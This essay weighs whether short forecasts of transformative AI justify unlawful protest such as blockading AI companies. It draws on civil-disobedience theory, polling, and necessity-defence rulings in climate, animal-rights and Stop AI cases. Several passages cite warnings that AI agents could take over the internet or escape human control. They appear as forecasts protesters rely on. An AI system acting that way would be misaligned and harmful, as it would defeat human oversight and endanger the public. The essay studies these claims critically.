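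Real blockades would achieve less per hour. Engineers can work from home or use another entrance, and a model in training runs on computers in other buildings, usually through the night. Competitors that aren't blockaded lose no time. A long occupation of a data centre could cause a much longer delay, but police who clear a lobby in two hours are unlikely to leave a data centre shut for weeks.

Beyond closing the door, a blockade might slow a company even more by attracting publicity, worrying investors, and making employees uncomfortable about stepping over protesters they half agree with. These effects depend on other people's decisions, so they take time too.

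### Doing both at once

Lawful work and protest can run side by side, although the comparison so far has treated them as alternatives or as steps that campaigners must take in order. While the woman sits in front of the door, other people can draft the bill, meet the legislators and collect signatures, and she can join them when the police release her.

A shortage of time gives protesters their best argument here. In the example above, spending a year on lawful means before the first sit-in lowers the sit-in campaign's chance of success by as much as 1.5 points, a loss protesters avoid if they start both efforts today. A short window is therefore a reason to doubt that lawful means must always come *first*, as the usual last-resort condition requires. It is not a reason to leave them out, because a sit-in meant to lead to a law will fail if nobody has written one.

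Running a blockade alongside a lawful campaign harms the campaign if anger at the blockade spreads to the lobbyists. Suppose a lawful campaign with a two-year delay has a 10 per cent chance of getting its bill adopted, and a blockade cuts this to 7 per cent without speeding anything up. With a median timeline of two years, the chance of a law in time falls from 5 per cent to 3.5. With a median of fifteen, it falls from 9.1 per cent to 6.4. The people harmed include campaigners who never agreed to the blockade, so protesters who want to act in parallel should at least find out what the lobbyists are doing and when.

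The timing of a protest within the legislative calendar matters more than a general sense of urgency. In Illinois, the AI amendment went from filing to final passage in 18 days in May. A blockade during those days might have sped up passage or lost the amendment some votes. In August, the law had been signed and its start date fixed, so a blockade could have brought the company's duties forward only by persuading legislators to pass another bill.

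## Whether a disputed forecast can justify skipping lawful steps

The people a blockade delays have not agreed to the forecast behind it. A courier who can't get into an AI company's building loses her afternoon even if she expects transformative AI in 2060, or never. Critics can argue that the protester lacks the evidence to impose that delay, or that every movement with a deadline could offer the same excuse. They can also argue that the protester had no right to make that decision for other people, in which case a better forecast would not justify the blockade.

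### How probable a short window has to be

A simple calculation seems to settle the matter in her favour. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the window closes within three years and everyone then dies, and that a sit-in today has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing this if it would otherwise happen. With about 8 billion people alive, the sit-in saves 80 lives on average (8 billion × 0.01 × 0.000001). By this calculation, almost no probability is too low to justify the sit-in, and the courier's afternoon barely counts.

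The weak point is the one chance in a million, for which she has no evidence. She can't even be sure that the sit-in helps. If it is slightly more likely to turn legislators against a ban than to win them over, the same arithmetic implies that it will lead to more deaths on average. With stakes this high, the odds of a short window hardly affect the answer, which depends almost entirely on whether the protest does more good than harm. Coca-Vila similarly thinks that some scholars writing about climate cases confuse the importance of what a protester wants to save with the likelihood that her act will save it. Even a crime committed to prevent human extinction must have some prospect of success to be justified.

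A more sensible standard requires stronger evidence the more a protester harms other people. Most of us would forgive a stranger who shoved us off the road on a fair chance that a lorry was about to hit us, but we would want the stranger to be nearly certain before breaking our leg to do it. Similarly, a one-in-ten chance that the window for action is short might be enough to justify blocking an entrance for an hour but far too low to justify wrecking a data centre. The one-in-ten figure is a judgement, and no theory of civil disobedience supplies a better one.

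A belief can also be well founded without being confident. A protester who has read the main forecasts and their critics, and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the window will close within three years, has a better basis for acting than one who is 90 per cent sure after watching a video. Brownlee asks for at least a little evidence. She defends an excuse for people who act on conviction, but rejects one version of it because it would mostly protect beliefs that fail minimal tests of logic and evidence, such as those of parents who treat a child's curable diabetes with prayer alone. The forecasts of AI in 2027 pass those tests easily, whatever their faults.

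The best answer to the demand for evidence is that disagreement among experts does not show that timelines are long. If one careful forecaster puts the chance that the window closes by 2029 at 60 per cent and another puts it at 5, somebody with no reason to prefer either should estimate about 32 per cent, near the average. A critic who says "the experts disagree, so there is plenty of time" is relying on the second forecast alone. The protester also has to lower her estimate from 60 per cent to take account of the second forecast.

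A rule that allows unlawful protest only after experts agree could also delay it until it is too late to be useful, because some sceptics may not change their minds until a dangerous system is already running.

A protester can check whether a new forecast survives criticism without waiting for everyone to accept it. This is worth doing because the AI Futures Project's dates moved by years in each direction within twelve months. If the window has a median length of two years and closes at a constant rate, there is about an 8 per cent chance that it closes during a three-month wait, and less than a 1 per cent chance that it closes during a week spent reading the objections. A protester might reasonably find the 8 per cent risk too high, but the risk from a week's delay is too small to justify acting before reading the objections.

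Brownlee writes that telling a person of conscience that she may do nothing in a crisis amounts to denying that there is a crisis. Brownlee could take the crisis as given when writing about climate change, but people disagree about whether an AI crisis is so near. Even if one is, a person who takes only lawful steps is still doing something. Brownlee's own example includes a lawful step, since she says that someone who sees a child drowning should at the very least shout for help.

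### Other people's deadlines

Suppose a man believes that advanced AI will cure most serious diseases soon after it arrives. About 60 million people die each year. He thinks AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, so each month of delay would mean 500,000 more deaths. On the afternoon a legislative committee is due to vote on a bill to pause AI development, he chains the doors of the committee room shut. If his protest has one chance in 10,000 of preventing a month's delay, it saves 50 lives on average by his estimate. He is sincere, the vote is imminent, and the deaths he fears are irreversible. If a sincere forecast excuses the woman from lobbying, it seems to excuse him as well.

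Jubb makes this kind of objection to Brownlee's earlier work, in which she defended a right to disobey the law on grounds of conscience. She counts a conviction as conscientious if the person holds it consistently, applies it to everyone, does not evade its consequences and is willing to communicate it. Jubb replies that almost any conviction can meet these conditions. Officials might, for example, conscientiously undermine liberal reforms of an authoritarian religious organisation. Since any issue can raise a deep moral question for somebody, he thinks such a right would put all regulation at risk.

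In her report for the British Columbia trial, Brownlee answers the related worry that tolerating climate protest would encourage spurious claims. She says that courts already face that problem whenever a defendant pleads necessity, and that it is unfair to hold conscientious protesters responsible for what other people independently decide to do. That is a good reason not to blame the woman for the man's decision to chain the doors, but to be consistent she still has to explain why her deadline counts and his does not.

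Brownlee also suggests that courts could apply Rawls's requirement that dissenting groups coordinate so that they do not all disobey at once. This would limit the amount of unlawful protest, but it would not separate good claims from bad, since the woman's group and the man's could agree to protest in alternate weeks.

A protester needs a standard that people outside her movement can check. *Cambio climático y desobediencia coercitiva* (García Gibson, 2022), a defence of disruptive climate protest, relies on near-unanimity among scientists that the climate is changing, that humans are causing it, and that continued emissions will probably kill or displace millions. Citizens who oppose strong climate policy often do so because they deny these facts. AI protesters cannot currently meet the standard of near-unanimity. But if it were the only standard, nobody could act on a warning about a new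 technology until the danger was familiar.

Brownlee borrows another test from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who lists three signs that later generations will condemn a practice. The arguments against it are already well known, its supporters appeal to tradition or human nature instead of offering moral reasons, and they avoid learning facts that would make them face what they are doing. The race to build stronger AI shows the first sign, but its supporters do offer moral reasons, including cures for disease. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage, which is a reason even if one thinks it a poor one. Appiah's test was also meant for existing practices, and it is little help in judging whether a prediction is sound.

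It makes more sense to judge a prediction by how the forecaster arrived at it. The criteria are whether she published dates and probabilities before the protest, whether critics can check her method, how her earlier forecasts turned out, and whether people who would prefer her to be wrong still accept her evidence. Short AI timelines do fairly well by these measures, except that outsiders can't check much of the evidence from inside the companies. The man at the committee room would need a comparable forecast of when the cures will arrive and how many people would die because of a pause. If he had one, he would meet the same standard, and anyone who accepted the woman's excuse would have to accept his. People who find that intolerable probably think that no forecast, however good, entitles someone to shut out a legislature. They should then consider whether a forecast can justify shutting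 out a courier.

### When the company agrees with the protester

AI protesters have unusual support for their forecast, because the companies they protest against have endorsed parts of it. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an immediate slowdown. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reports that Amodei fears a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI quickly agreed. Within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

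Because these companies have acknowledged that AI timelines may be short, none of them can credibly tell a judge or a reporter that a protester with a three-year forecast is merely speculating. Their admissions weaken their own complaints about the blockade but not the courier's, since she never endorsed such a forecast.

Amodei's warning may also be narrower than the protesters want. A hijacked internet would be a disaster, but people could probably recover from it. Semafor reports that in another essay he thought powerful AI could be two years away and catastrophe was plausible but not inevitable. The industry is also divided. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) appeared four days after the call for a slowdown. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic, and Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns,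 according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

Relying on these warnings also creates a difficulty for the protesters. On the same day, Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, asked for a national law that would require companies to test their most advanced models and let the government block unsafe ones. If Anthropic is sincere, such a law has the support of a company that could have been one of its richest opponents, and the lawful route looks more promising than it did. If Anthropic is only posturing, its warnings are weaker evidence. The protesters could answer that Anthropic believes its forecast but will still lobby for a weak law. That is quite possible, but they would need to know how the company lobbies to show it.

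Amodei does support the protesters' claim that governments are slow. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The comparison also supports the case for lobbying, because Treebeard's people eventually go to war after about three days of debate.

### Whether the argument stops at sit-ins

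After a blockade that achieves nothing, the protester still believes the same forecast and has less time. If urgency justified the blockade, it seems to justify something harsher next, and the claim that time is short does not limit how far she may go.

Under Brownlee's rule of parsimony, a protester's act must be no more severe than averting the threat requires, and not significantly more severe than the threat itself. If the threat is everyone's death, nothing a protester could do would be more severe, so the second condition never restrains her. The first still limits her to what is needed, but each time a mild method fails, she can claim that a more severe one is needed. Brownlee's separate requirement that civil disobedience minimise harm and promote dialogue is a better limit because it doesn't depend on how severe the threat is.

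Jubb offers a different one, based on the kind of government the protesters oppose. He compares the African National Congress, which began sabotaging government installations in apartheid South Africa in 1961, with British campaigners who organised mass refusal to pay Margaret Thatcher's poll tax. He thinks the British campaigners were entitled to obstruct collection of the tax but would have been wrong to destroy electricity substations. Thatcher had won an election in which almost every adult could vote, while the South African government excluded most of its people from politics. On Jubb's view, protesters in the United States could not move from blocking doorways to sabotaging data centres just because their deadline was close, since a shorter deadline does not change how the country chooses its government.

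If harsher acts need stronger proof, a disputed forecast that is only strong enough to justify a sit-in does not justify sabotage when the sit-in fails, because the failure is not evidence about when transformative AI will arrive.

### Who may decide

Coca-Vila's objection would stand even if every forecaster agreed. He distinguishes two readings of the legal rule that a defendant must have had no lawful alternative. Under the reading he calls moral, a court asks whether any lawful method would have worked, and a protester facing a short enough deadline might win. He prefers a reading he calls jurisdictional, taken from the legal theorists Michael Pawlik and Malcolm Thorburn, under which the court asks whose job it was to deal with the danger.

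On this view, necessity allows a citizen to stand in for the state when no official is there to act. A hiker who breaks into a cabin in a blizzard does roughly what a rescue officer would have done, and she may do it only because no officer is present. When she says there is "no time", she means that an official could not arrive soon enough. When the woman at the company's door says it, she means that officials are available and have heard the warnings but will act too late. Coca-Vila would say that the decision still belongs to those officials, even if they are making it badly. Germany's constitutional court found the country's climate law inadequate, but he argued that it was up to the German parliament to amend the law and that the ruling did not justify unlawful protest.

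He is especially critical of indirect disobedience, in which the protester breaks a law whose authority nobody disputes. He objects, as the courier could, that she expects other people to put up with a violation of their rights so that she can spread her message.

Coca-Vila's theory concerns only the criminal defence, though his charge of arrogance is a moral one. He assumes a democracy that works tolerably well, and he concedes that his argument will not convince people who deny that Western countries have one.

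Brownlee has a lower opinion of legislatures. Their members work under pressure from party leaders, the media, well-funded lobbyists and the fear of losing office, and she doubts that they always weigh the reasons for a policy better than soldiers or environmentalists do. The richest people also tend to be heard the most. Protesters who step just outside the law can get a hearing for a view that politicians have ignored, and so repair what the legal scholar Daniel Markovits calls a democratic deficit. Robin Celikates goes further and, as Jubb reports, regards disobedience as a counterweight to state institutions that grow rigid and often shut citizens out.

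These are good reasons to reject the idea that all unlawful protest is undemocratic. They help the urgency argument less, because they justify protest as a way to repair a democratic process that has failed. A legislature that spends a year on hearings about AI may be slow but still listen to everyone. An AI researcher may well understand the danger better than a senator does, but that knowledge does not by itself give the researcher the right to decide, just as a doctor's knowledge does not give the doctor the right to choose what patients eat. Brownlee's strongest claims, that protesters rectify wrongs and steady their society, are also about causes that are "indisputably just". Preventing extinction is such a cause, but it is disputed whether a particular company is about to cause extinction.

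García Gibson is more candid than either side about how disruption harms a democracy. He starts from the principle that people should not illegally influence a democratic decision, because doing so gives them more than an equal share of influence. The principle allows persuasion but not coercion, which for him includes making it burdensome to keep things as they are. Blocking roads might be persuasion the first time, but after Extinction Rebellion, a British climate movement, had disrupted London at least ten times, he doubted that it was still only telling people something they had not heard.

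García Gibson is largely unconvinced by arguments that coercive climate protest is democratic. Most climate activists come from the middle and upper classes, and many have been to university. Green parties sit in most European parliaments, and the US Congress has debated climate change since at least 2007. He suspects that governments do too little partly because many voters do not care. He concludes that some coercive climate protest is undemocratic but still permissible, because democratic decisions lose their protection when they infringe basic rights, such as the rights to food, water and shelter.

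Some of his reasons would apply even more strongly to AI. Voters can reverse most bad decisions at a later election, but they can't bring back people who have starved, and if everyone died there would be no later election. He also compares how much different demands take from other citizens. Forcing a legislature to debate a question, or to settle it sooner, leaves the answer to the legislature, but forcing it to adopt a particular solution does not.

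García Gibson's answer to the problem of human error works less well for AI than for climate change. Critics say that people judge rights so unreliably that they should settle disagreements by vote. He replies that if we are that unreliable, we should also doubt the principle against illegal influence. This does not quite follow, because someone can be much surer that citizens deserve an equal say than that AI will escape control by 2029. His better reply is that climate change is a special case because the scientists agree. AI protesters cannot use that reply, so his defence covers them only if the forecast is right, and the people they delay cannot know whether it is.

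García Gibson also writes about pressure on governments. A sit-in at a private company does not directly coerce any voter or legislator. But if the law allows the company's research, protesters who stop it by force impose a ban that no legislature passed.

### What a majority has and has not authorised

Coca-Vila relies partly on the fact that climate protesters often want things most voters do not. AI protesters can cite polling in reply. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 American adults in late September 2026. Of these, 64 per cent said AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8 per cent said too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Among Democrats, 76 per cent said too quickly, as did 54 per cent of Republicans.

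This opinion had persisted since at least February, when Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found 63 per cent giving the same answer in a survey that let people say they were not sure. About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

So a protester who asks for slower development is not imposing an unusual preference on everyone else, and the charge of arrogance fits her less well than it fits many climate protesters. But the poll question was about pace, and people can think AI is moving too fast because they are worried about their jobs or about data centres, and still expect superhuman AI in forty years or never. The question did not mention a ban, so the result is not evidence that most people want development to stop. Ortutay and Sanders note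 that about half of adults also thought it highly important for the government to promote technological innovation. The pollsters did not ask about blocking doors either, so the 64 per cent were not expressing approval of that tactic.

A clear majority in a poll gives legislators a reason to act, but it isn't a decision and doesn't authorize the woman at the door to act for them. Legislators have to choose between particular bills, find out who would pay for each, and hear from those who would lose. People answering a telephone poll do none of this, and they may care more about rents or hospitals when they vote.

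The figures may even weaken her case, because a majority that already agrees with her is not the immovable majority Rawls meant. She also has less to tell people by breaking the law if two-thirds of them already share her view. She could respond that politicians are ignoring the majority, which is the kind of failure Brownlee has in mind, and the public does seem to expect little of politicians. In Labow's report, 39 per cent of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* found that 63 per cent of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly.

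Public distrust doesn't show that representatives have refused to act, though. AP-NORC finished its interviews five weeks before the midterm elections, and the Congress that Americans elected in November does not meet until January 2027. In December 2026, the woman can only guess whether it will defy the public. She will have much better evidence of defiance if the new Congress does nothing while the polls stay where they are.

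The poll best supports a demand about speed. If her complaint is that legislators are too slow, she can demand that they vote on a slowdown by a certain date and leave the result to them. García Gibson points out that Extinction Rebellion's 2019 campaign asked for a citizens' assembly to choose among climate policies, without prescribing the choice. Protesters who insist on a permanent ban claim much more, and the poll's 64 per cent gives them much less support. Even forcing a vote pushes other people's concerns down the agenda, so it still needs a justification, though a less demanding one.

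### Positions in between

Jubb treats a government's authority as a matter of degree. He can therefore say that a government that responds to its people but treats them unequally may be a fair target for organised obstruction, though not for a general campaign to bring it down: "The boundaries of acquiescence can legitimately be tested, but they cannot be forced." His view gives a reason to look for a middle position on lawful steps, whereas much of this dispute assumes that protesters must either try every such step first or be free to ignore them.

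The required evidence can vary in the same way. Protesters who stay on the pavement for ten minutes after the police tell them to leave hardly harm anyone, and a modest chance that time is short might excuse them. Blocking one entrance while another stays open burdens strangers more, and closing a main road burdens them far more. Brownlee wants people who block roads to avoid ambulance routes, to alert the emergency services beforehand where they can, and to move aside when a vehicle has to get through. A protester who takes these precautions does not need to be as certain of her forecast, because she does less damage if it is wrong.

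Lawful work alongside the protest would also weaken the objection about authority. If the woman submits a bill, answers its critics and accepts a vote on it, she is still asking the people with the right to decide, whereas a group that only blocks doors gives them no proposal to consider.

She could also say in advance what would show her to be wrong, though this takes some care because a forecast in percentages is consistent with almost any outcome. Suppose she gives equal credence to two views. The faster one gives an 80 per cent chance that AI able to replace human AI researchers arrives within two years, and the slower one gives 10 per cent. If two years pass without it, her credence in the faster view should fall from 50 per cent to about 18 (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, against 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for the slower one). She might therefore announce today that she will stop breaking the law if that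 credence drops below 25 per cent, and name the test results she would accept as evidence in the meantime.

The courier could hold her to such a promise, and it would apply just as well to the man with the chain. But it would be awkward to keep. A campaigner who had followed the AI Futures Project and made this promise in April 2025 might have had to stop in December, when the group moved its date for automated coding several years later, and then had grounds to start again in November 2026, after eleven months in which she could have lobbied.

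## How courts have judged claims that time was running out

A protester who blocks a company's door because she believes time is running out may have to defend that belief in court. Climate activists have done so many times. Bluwstein, Demay and Benoit (2023), in *Civil Disobedience on Trial in Switzerland*, counted about 30 nonviolent climate actions there since autumn 2018, which had led to at least 200 criminal trials. In Switzerland, Germany and France, lower courts have occasionally acquitted activists because of the climate emergency, and higher courts have then overturned the acquittals. The courts' reasons matter more to AI protesters than how often activists won, because an argument that fails on one element of the necessity defence may still succeed on another.

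### Whether the danger was close enough

On 22 November 2018, activists occupied a Credit Suisse branch in Lausanne and played tennis in the lobby. They wanted to draw attention to the tennis champion Roger Federer's role as an ambassador for the bank, which financed fossil fuel projects. In January 2020 a district judge acquitted them on grounds of necessity. Marcel Niggli, a leading Swiss professor of criminal law, thought the judge should be fired.

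The canton's appeal court reversed the acquittal later that year. It accepted that the activists faced an imminent danger, but found that they had other ways to respond. In 2021, however, the Federal Supreme Court held that there was no immediate, short-term danger of the kind the defence requires.

The woman at the AI company's door would probably fail the Federal Supreme Court's test, since she says the danger may be three years away. She could answer, like the crew of the leaking ship, that the last chance to prevent a disaster may come long before the disaster. The cantonal judges accepted that there was an imminent emergency, even though the danger was slow, but they still asked what else the activists could have done. Their ruling is therefore a stronger objection to the urgency argument as a moral claim than the Federal Supreme Court's.

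In *People v. Hsiung*, decided in April 2026, a California appeal court considered whether the defendant's behaviour suggested an emergency. He had co-founded Direct Action Everywhere, an animal rights group whose members entered a chicken farm and a duck farm without permission. Simpson explains in *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case* that the defence in California requires an emergency, a threat of physical harm and no lawful alternative. The group had taken legal advice, hired a vet to assess earlier footage and trained teams for different roles, including rescuers in biohazard suits. It entered both farms during or just before a large animal rights conference in Berkeley. The judges thought that so much preparation undermined any claim that he had no choice.

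That reasoning suits a house fire better than a slow danger. The leak is just as dangerous to a crew that spends a week planning its mutiny. Planning still counts against protesters, because if they had months to prepare a trespass, they also had months to try something lawful, and they need to explain why they did not.

Washington State's necessity defence has no separate imminence requirement. A protester with a three-year forecast therefore has a better chance there than in Switzerland, but she must still show that she had no reasonable lawful alternative.

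### George Taylor's record of failed appeals

George Taylor, a clergyman and climate activist, had long worried about the coal and oil trains that passed through Spokane, Washington. On 29 September 2016 he protested on railway property. He refused to leave but let the police arrest him. Prosecutors charged him with trespass and obstructing a train. A district judge heard from three experts and decided that Taylor could argue necessity at trial, but a superior court reversed that decision. The state's court of appeals upheld the reversal, reasoning that there "are always reasonable legal alternatives to disobeying constitutional laws".

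The appeals court's rule is close to the one Judge Boochever had adopted for federal cases in *Schoon*, and it would defeat almost any protester's defense. Justice Owens (2021) rejected it, writing for the state supreme court in *State ex rel. Haskell v. Spokane County District Court*. She pointed out that a hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a snowstorm could in theory have lobbied earlier for an exemption to the trespass law, but no sensible court would hold that against him. Lawful alternatives always exist in the abstract, she wrote, but one that has "repeatedly failed when attempted" is not reasonable.

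Taylor had voted for green candidates, written to both of the state's US senators and a member of the House, visited government offices and delivered petitions. He had also asked the city council for measures against coal dust and oil spills, testified on railway issues and worked on a local initiative to regulate the trains. Tom Hastings, an expert on nonviolent resistance, testified that Taylor had taken reasonable lawful steps before his arrest and that they had failed.

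An earlier Washington case, *State v. Ward* (2019), had rested on the same kind of history. Ken Ward, who closed a valve on an oil pipeline, offered evidence that he had spent more than 40 years in environmental movements and that most of those efforts had failed. The court of appeals held that a jury should decide whether he still had reasonable alternatives.

These rulings do little to help someone who skips lawful steps. Taylor and Ward won the right to argue necessity because they could show what they had tried, much as Rawls's dissenter can point to appeals that the majority ignored. A newcomer could cite other people's failed attempts, as Brownlee would allow, but neither ruling decides whether a court would accept those in place of the defendant's own.

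The supreme court decided only that Taylor had enough evidence to put the defence to a jury, and did not acquit him. At that stage, the judges had to read his evidence in the way most favourable to him. At trial, he would have to show that each element was more likely true than not (a preponderance of the evidence), and the jurors would be free to disbelieve his experts.

Taylor also feared a train derailment, a more familiar danger than climate change. One of his experts, Fred Millar, described derailments in Montana and Oregon of coal and oil trains that had travelled through Spokane, and called the danger to the city imminent and grave. Jurors can picture an oil train derailing downtown because such accidents have happened. An AI protester who predicts human extinction has no past example to describe, so more of her defence depends on the forecast.

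### Having no time to try

Owens wrote in her opinion that a defendant can put the question of lawful alternatives to a jury by offering evidence that they tried the lawful alternative, that there was a history of futile attempts at it, or that they "had no time to try it". She listed these separately, so a newcomer with no record of lawful attempts could rely on the lack of time.

Owens took the phrase from *State v. Parker*, in which the defendant testified that he feared for his life after a shooting. The defendant lost because he had never contacted the police or shown that doing so would be futile. There, having no time means being unable to make a telephone call. The woman at the company's door has had time to write to her representative, but she objects that the letter would take too long to work.

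Elsewhere in the opinion, Owens comes closer to accepting that complaint. She concluded that whether a lawful alternative is reasonable depends on whether it "would be effective in avoiding the purported harm". This is nearly Brownlee's idea of relative futility, and it is the best support for the urgency argument in any of these judgments. But Taylor's case did not test this standard, because he had already tried the alternatives, and the supreme court did not say how it would treat a defendant who had years to try them and did not.

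Such a defendant would also have a problem of proof. In Washington, the test is whether she *reasonably believed* her crime was necessary, so a well-supported forecast might help her even if it gave only a modest chance of disaster soon. But the test for alternatives is whether a reasonable one *existed*. A prosecutor could point to how quickly Illinois passed its AI law as evidence of such an alternative. The defendant would reply that the law bans nothing, and jurors might agree with her.

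### Alternatives that defendants had not tried

Besides the planning, the California judges in *Hsiung* considered whether the defendant had tried a lawful alternative. State law lets a private person complain of animal cruelty and obtain official action, and they found no evidence that he had used this procedure. He could have tried it without first winning a national argument about farming. An AI protester should expect to be asked whether she used any complaint procedure that covers the danger she fears, though one that deals only with harm already done would be little use to her.

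Swiss judges often hold that civil disobedience is unjustified until protesters have exhausted every political avenue, according to Bluwstein and colleagues. Citizens there can force a national vote by collecting 100,000 signatures in 18 months. Activists answer that other people have tried and failed, that campaigns need a lot of money, and that they are in court because earlier attempts came to nothing.

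Bluwstein and colleagues see a contradiction in the judges' position. The judges reject civil disobedience as foreign to Swiss democracy, yet tell activists to engage in legal politics before they break the law, which suggests that disobedience could be acceptable afterwards. The judges could be consistent if they think that nobody ever finishes with legal politics, but then nobody could meet the requirement to exhaust lawful means first. The Swiss requirement is also harsher than it sounds when time is short. Someone who expects to have only two years could spend 18 months collecting signatures and still have no vote, let alone a law.

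In September 2019 a French judge acquitted two climate activists who had taken Emmanuel Macron's portrait from a town hall in Lyon. He reasoned that citizens of a democracy need ways to express themselves besides voting, and treated the removal as a substitute for a dialogue that the president had made impossible. An appeal court convicted the activists four months later. The first judge's reasoning depended on the president's refusal to listen, so it would have applied equally if the climate crisis were fifty years away.

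### Whether the act could prevent the harm

Washington's state courts are more generous than the federal courts, which demand a direct causal link between the crime and averting the harm. Owens required Taylor to show that he was attempting to avoid or minimise the harm, not that he had succeeded.

This generosity mattered a lot because Taylor had planned his protest to have little direct effect. He chose a time when no trains were due, notified the railway company in advance, damaged nothing, and held up the train yard for only 45 minutes. Those precautions helped him on proportionality, since the court could weigh a trivial harm against climate change and exploding oil trains. But they would have weakened his case under a strict test of causation, because a protest that stops no trains cannot prevent a derailment and can affect the climate only by persuading other people to act.

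An activist in Flensburg, in northern Germany, occupied a tree and so prevented a developer from felling it to make way for a hotel. A local judge acquitted the activist in November 2022, accepting climate necessity as a justification, but the higher regional court in Schleswig overturned the acquittal in August 2023. While it lasted, the occupation could protect the tree, but saving a few trees in one town makes no measurable difference to global temperatures.

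A blockade of an AI company has the same weakness. Protesters who reply that they hope to change public opinion are describing the indirect method that *Schoon* excludes from the federal defence.

### Whose life is in danger

The Swiss Federal Supreme Court had another reason for rejecting the tennis players' defence. It found that the climate emergency affected none of the players' individual legal interests, and that individuals may not use necessity to defend goods that belong to everyone. Many Swiss legal scholars agree that an emergency in criminal law must concern private rights, such as a person's life or health, rather than a common good such as the climate.

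AI protesters might do better on this point. Someone who fears that AI will kill everyone wants to protect her own life too, and the danger to her is still personal even though everyone else shares it. Climate activists can make a similar argument about heatwaves and floods, but they have to connect global warming with a particular threat to themselves, whereas a prediction of extinction already includes everyone. A student who objects to AI because it may corrupt politics would be defending a common good rather than a personal interest.

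A judge who accepted this argument could still reject the defence because there was no immediate danger, or because, as Coca-Vila argues, the decision belongs to parliament.

### Defences that do not need a deadline

Because the necessity defence is effectively unavailable to them, Swiss activists have turned to the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects free expression in Article 10 and peaceful assembly in Article 11. They have had much more success with this defence. All three levels of the Swiss courts upheld the acquittal of activists who had joined an unauthorised sit-in in Geneva during the global climate strike of March 2019. An appeal court in Fribourg acquitted Extinction Rebellion members who had blocked one of several entrances to a shopping centre.

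A Zürich district judge announced that he would decide all future climate cases of this kind on the basis of the convention. The chief prosecutor asked for his removal from those cases, and the cantonal court agreed.

None of these defendants had to prove that time was short, because people can have a right to assemble about a danger that is fifty years off or doesn't exist. The Federal Supreme Court refused to apply this right to the tennis players because they had assembled inside a private bank, a limit that also matters to anyone planning to sit in a corporate lobby. In September 2023, at least one Swiss climate protest case was pending at the European Court of Human Rights, and Bluwstein and colleagues expected several more to follow.

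English climate activists have also relied on the Criminal Damage Act 1971, which excuses people who honestly believe that the owner would have consented to the damage if he had known about it and its circumstances. They argued that owners who understood the climate crisis would have consented. In March 2024 the Court of Appeal, ruling on a point of law referred by the Attorney General, held that the circumstances of the damage do not include the protester's political beliefs or the facts about climate change. The ruling does not address necessity, but it stops defendants from using the consent defence to put the urgency of their cause before a jury.

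Some defendants have argued that they honestly believed they were in a state of necessity, even if they were not. In October 2018 an activist left red handprints on the front of a Credit Suisse branch in Geneva. Cantonal judges accepted that the activist had acted either in real necessity or in what Swiss law calls putative necessity, a mistaken belief that the emergency existed. The Federal Supreme Court overturned that verdict. The cantonal court then imposed a symbolically small fine because the motive was honourable, and the prosecutor appealed successfully. The federal judges held that no political motive, however honourable, can justify damage to property.

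The court in *Hsiung* was more lenient toward sincere mistakes. It decided that the animal rights activist could ask a jury to consider his good-faith but mistaken belief that necessity made his trespass lawful. This applied only to charges that required specific intent, which were conspiracy and trespass with intent to interfere with a business. The court reversed his convictions on two counts for that reason but left in place the one for refusing to leave private property.

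The mistake has to be about the law. The activist had opinions from a law professor and a former prosecutor that his plans were lawful, and Simpson warns that a convenient opinion from a sympathetic lawyer may not be enough. An AI forecast, however good, would not establish such a mistake, since a protester can be certain that AI will kill everyone by 2029 and still know that chaining a door is illegal.

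Brownlee's evidence had only mixed success in the Canadian case *R. v. Breen*, because the court left out her pages on last resort. A protester who believed time was running out would most have wanted the court to adopt those pages.

### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

Stop AI had wanted to argue necessity since its first prosecutions. It announced that Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter would stand trial in January 2025 for blocking OpenAI's entrance twice and the road outside once in the autumn of 2024. The group wrote that their actions were justified because OpenAI "is building something that could kill everyone". This justification addresses the size of the harm, but not how soon it would come or what else they could have done.

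The case that reached a jury concerned a later blockade, on 22 February 2025, when Stop AI members chained the front doors of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years, sat down in front of the doors. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, police told the protesters that they were on private property and could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused, and the police cited them and cut the chains.

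KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* reports that the blockade took place on a Saturday, when the offices were closed, which would be a problem for any necessity defence. Before he locked the doors, Reichstadter claimed a "right of necessity" to stop "an imminent threat to our lives". But the chain interrupted very little work, and the protesters could have displayed the same signs from the pavement. The blockade could have averted harm only through publicity.

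At a press conference that November, Kaufmyn said she and her co-defendants believed there was "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years", and asked what other people would do if they believed the same. The defendants admitted obstructing the company's business. They told KQED that they were going to court to raise awareness rather than to prove their innocence.

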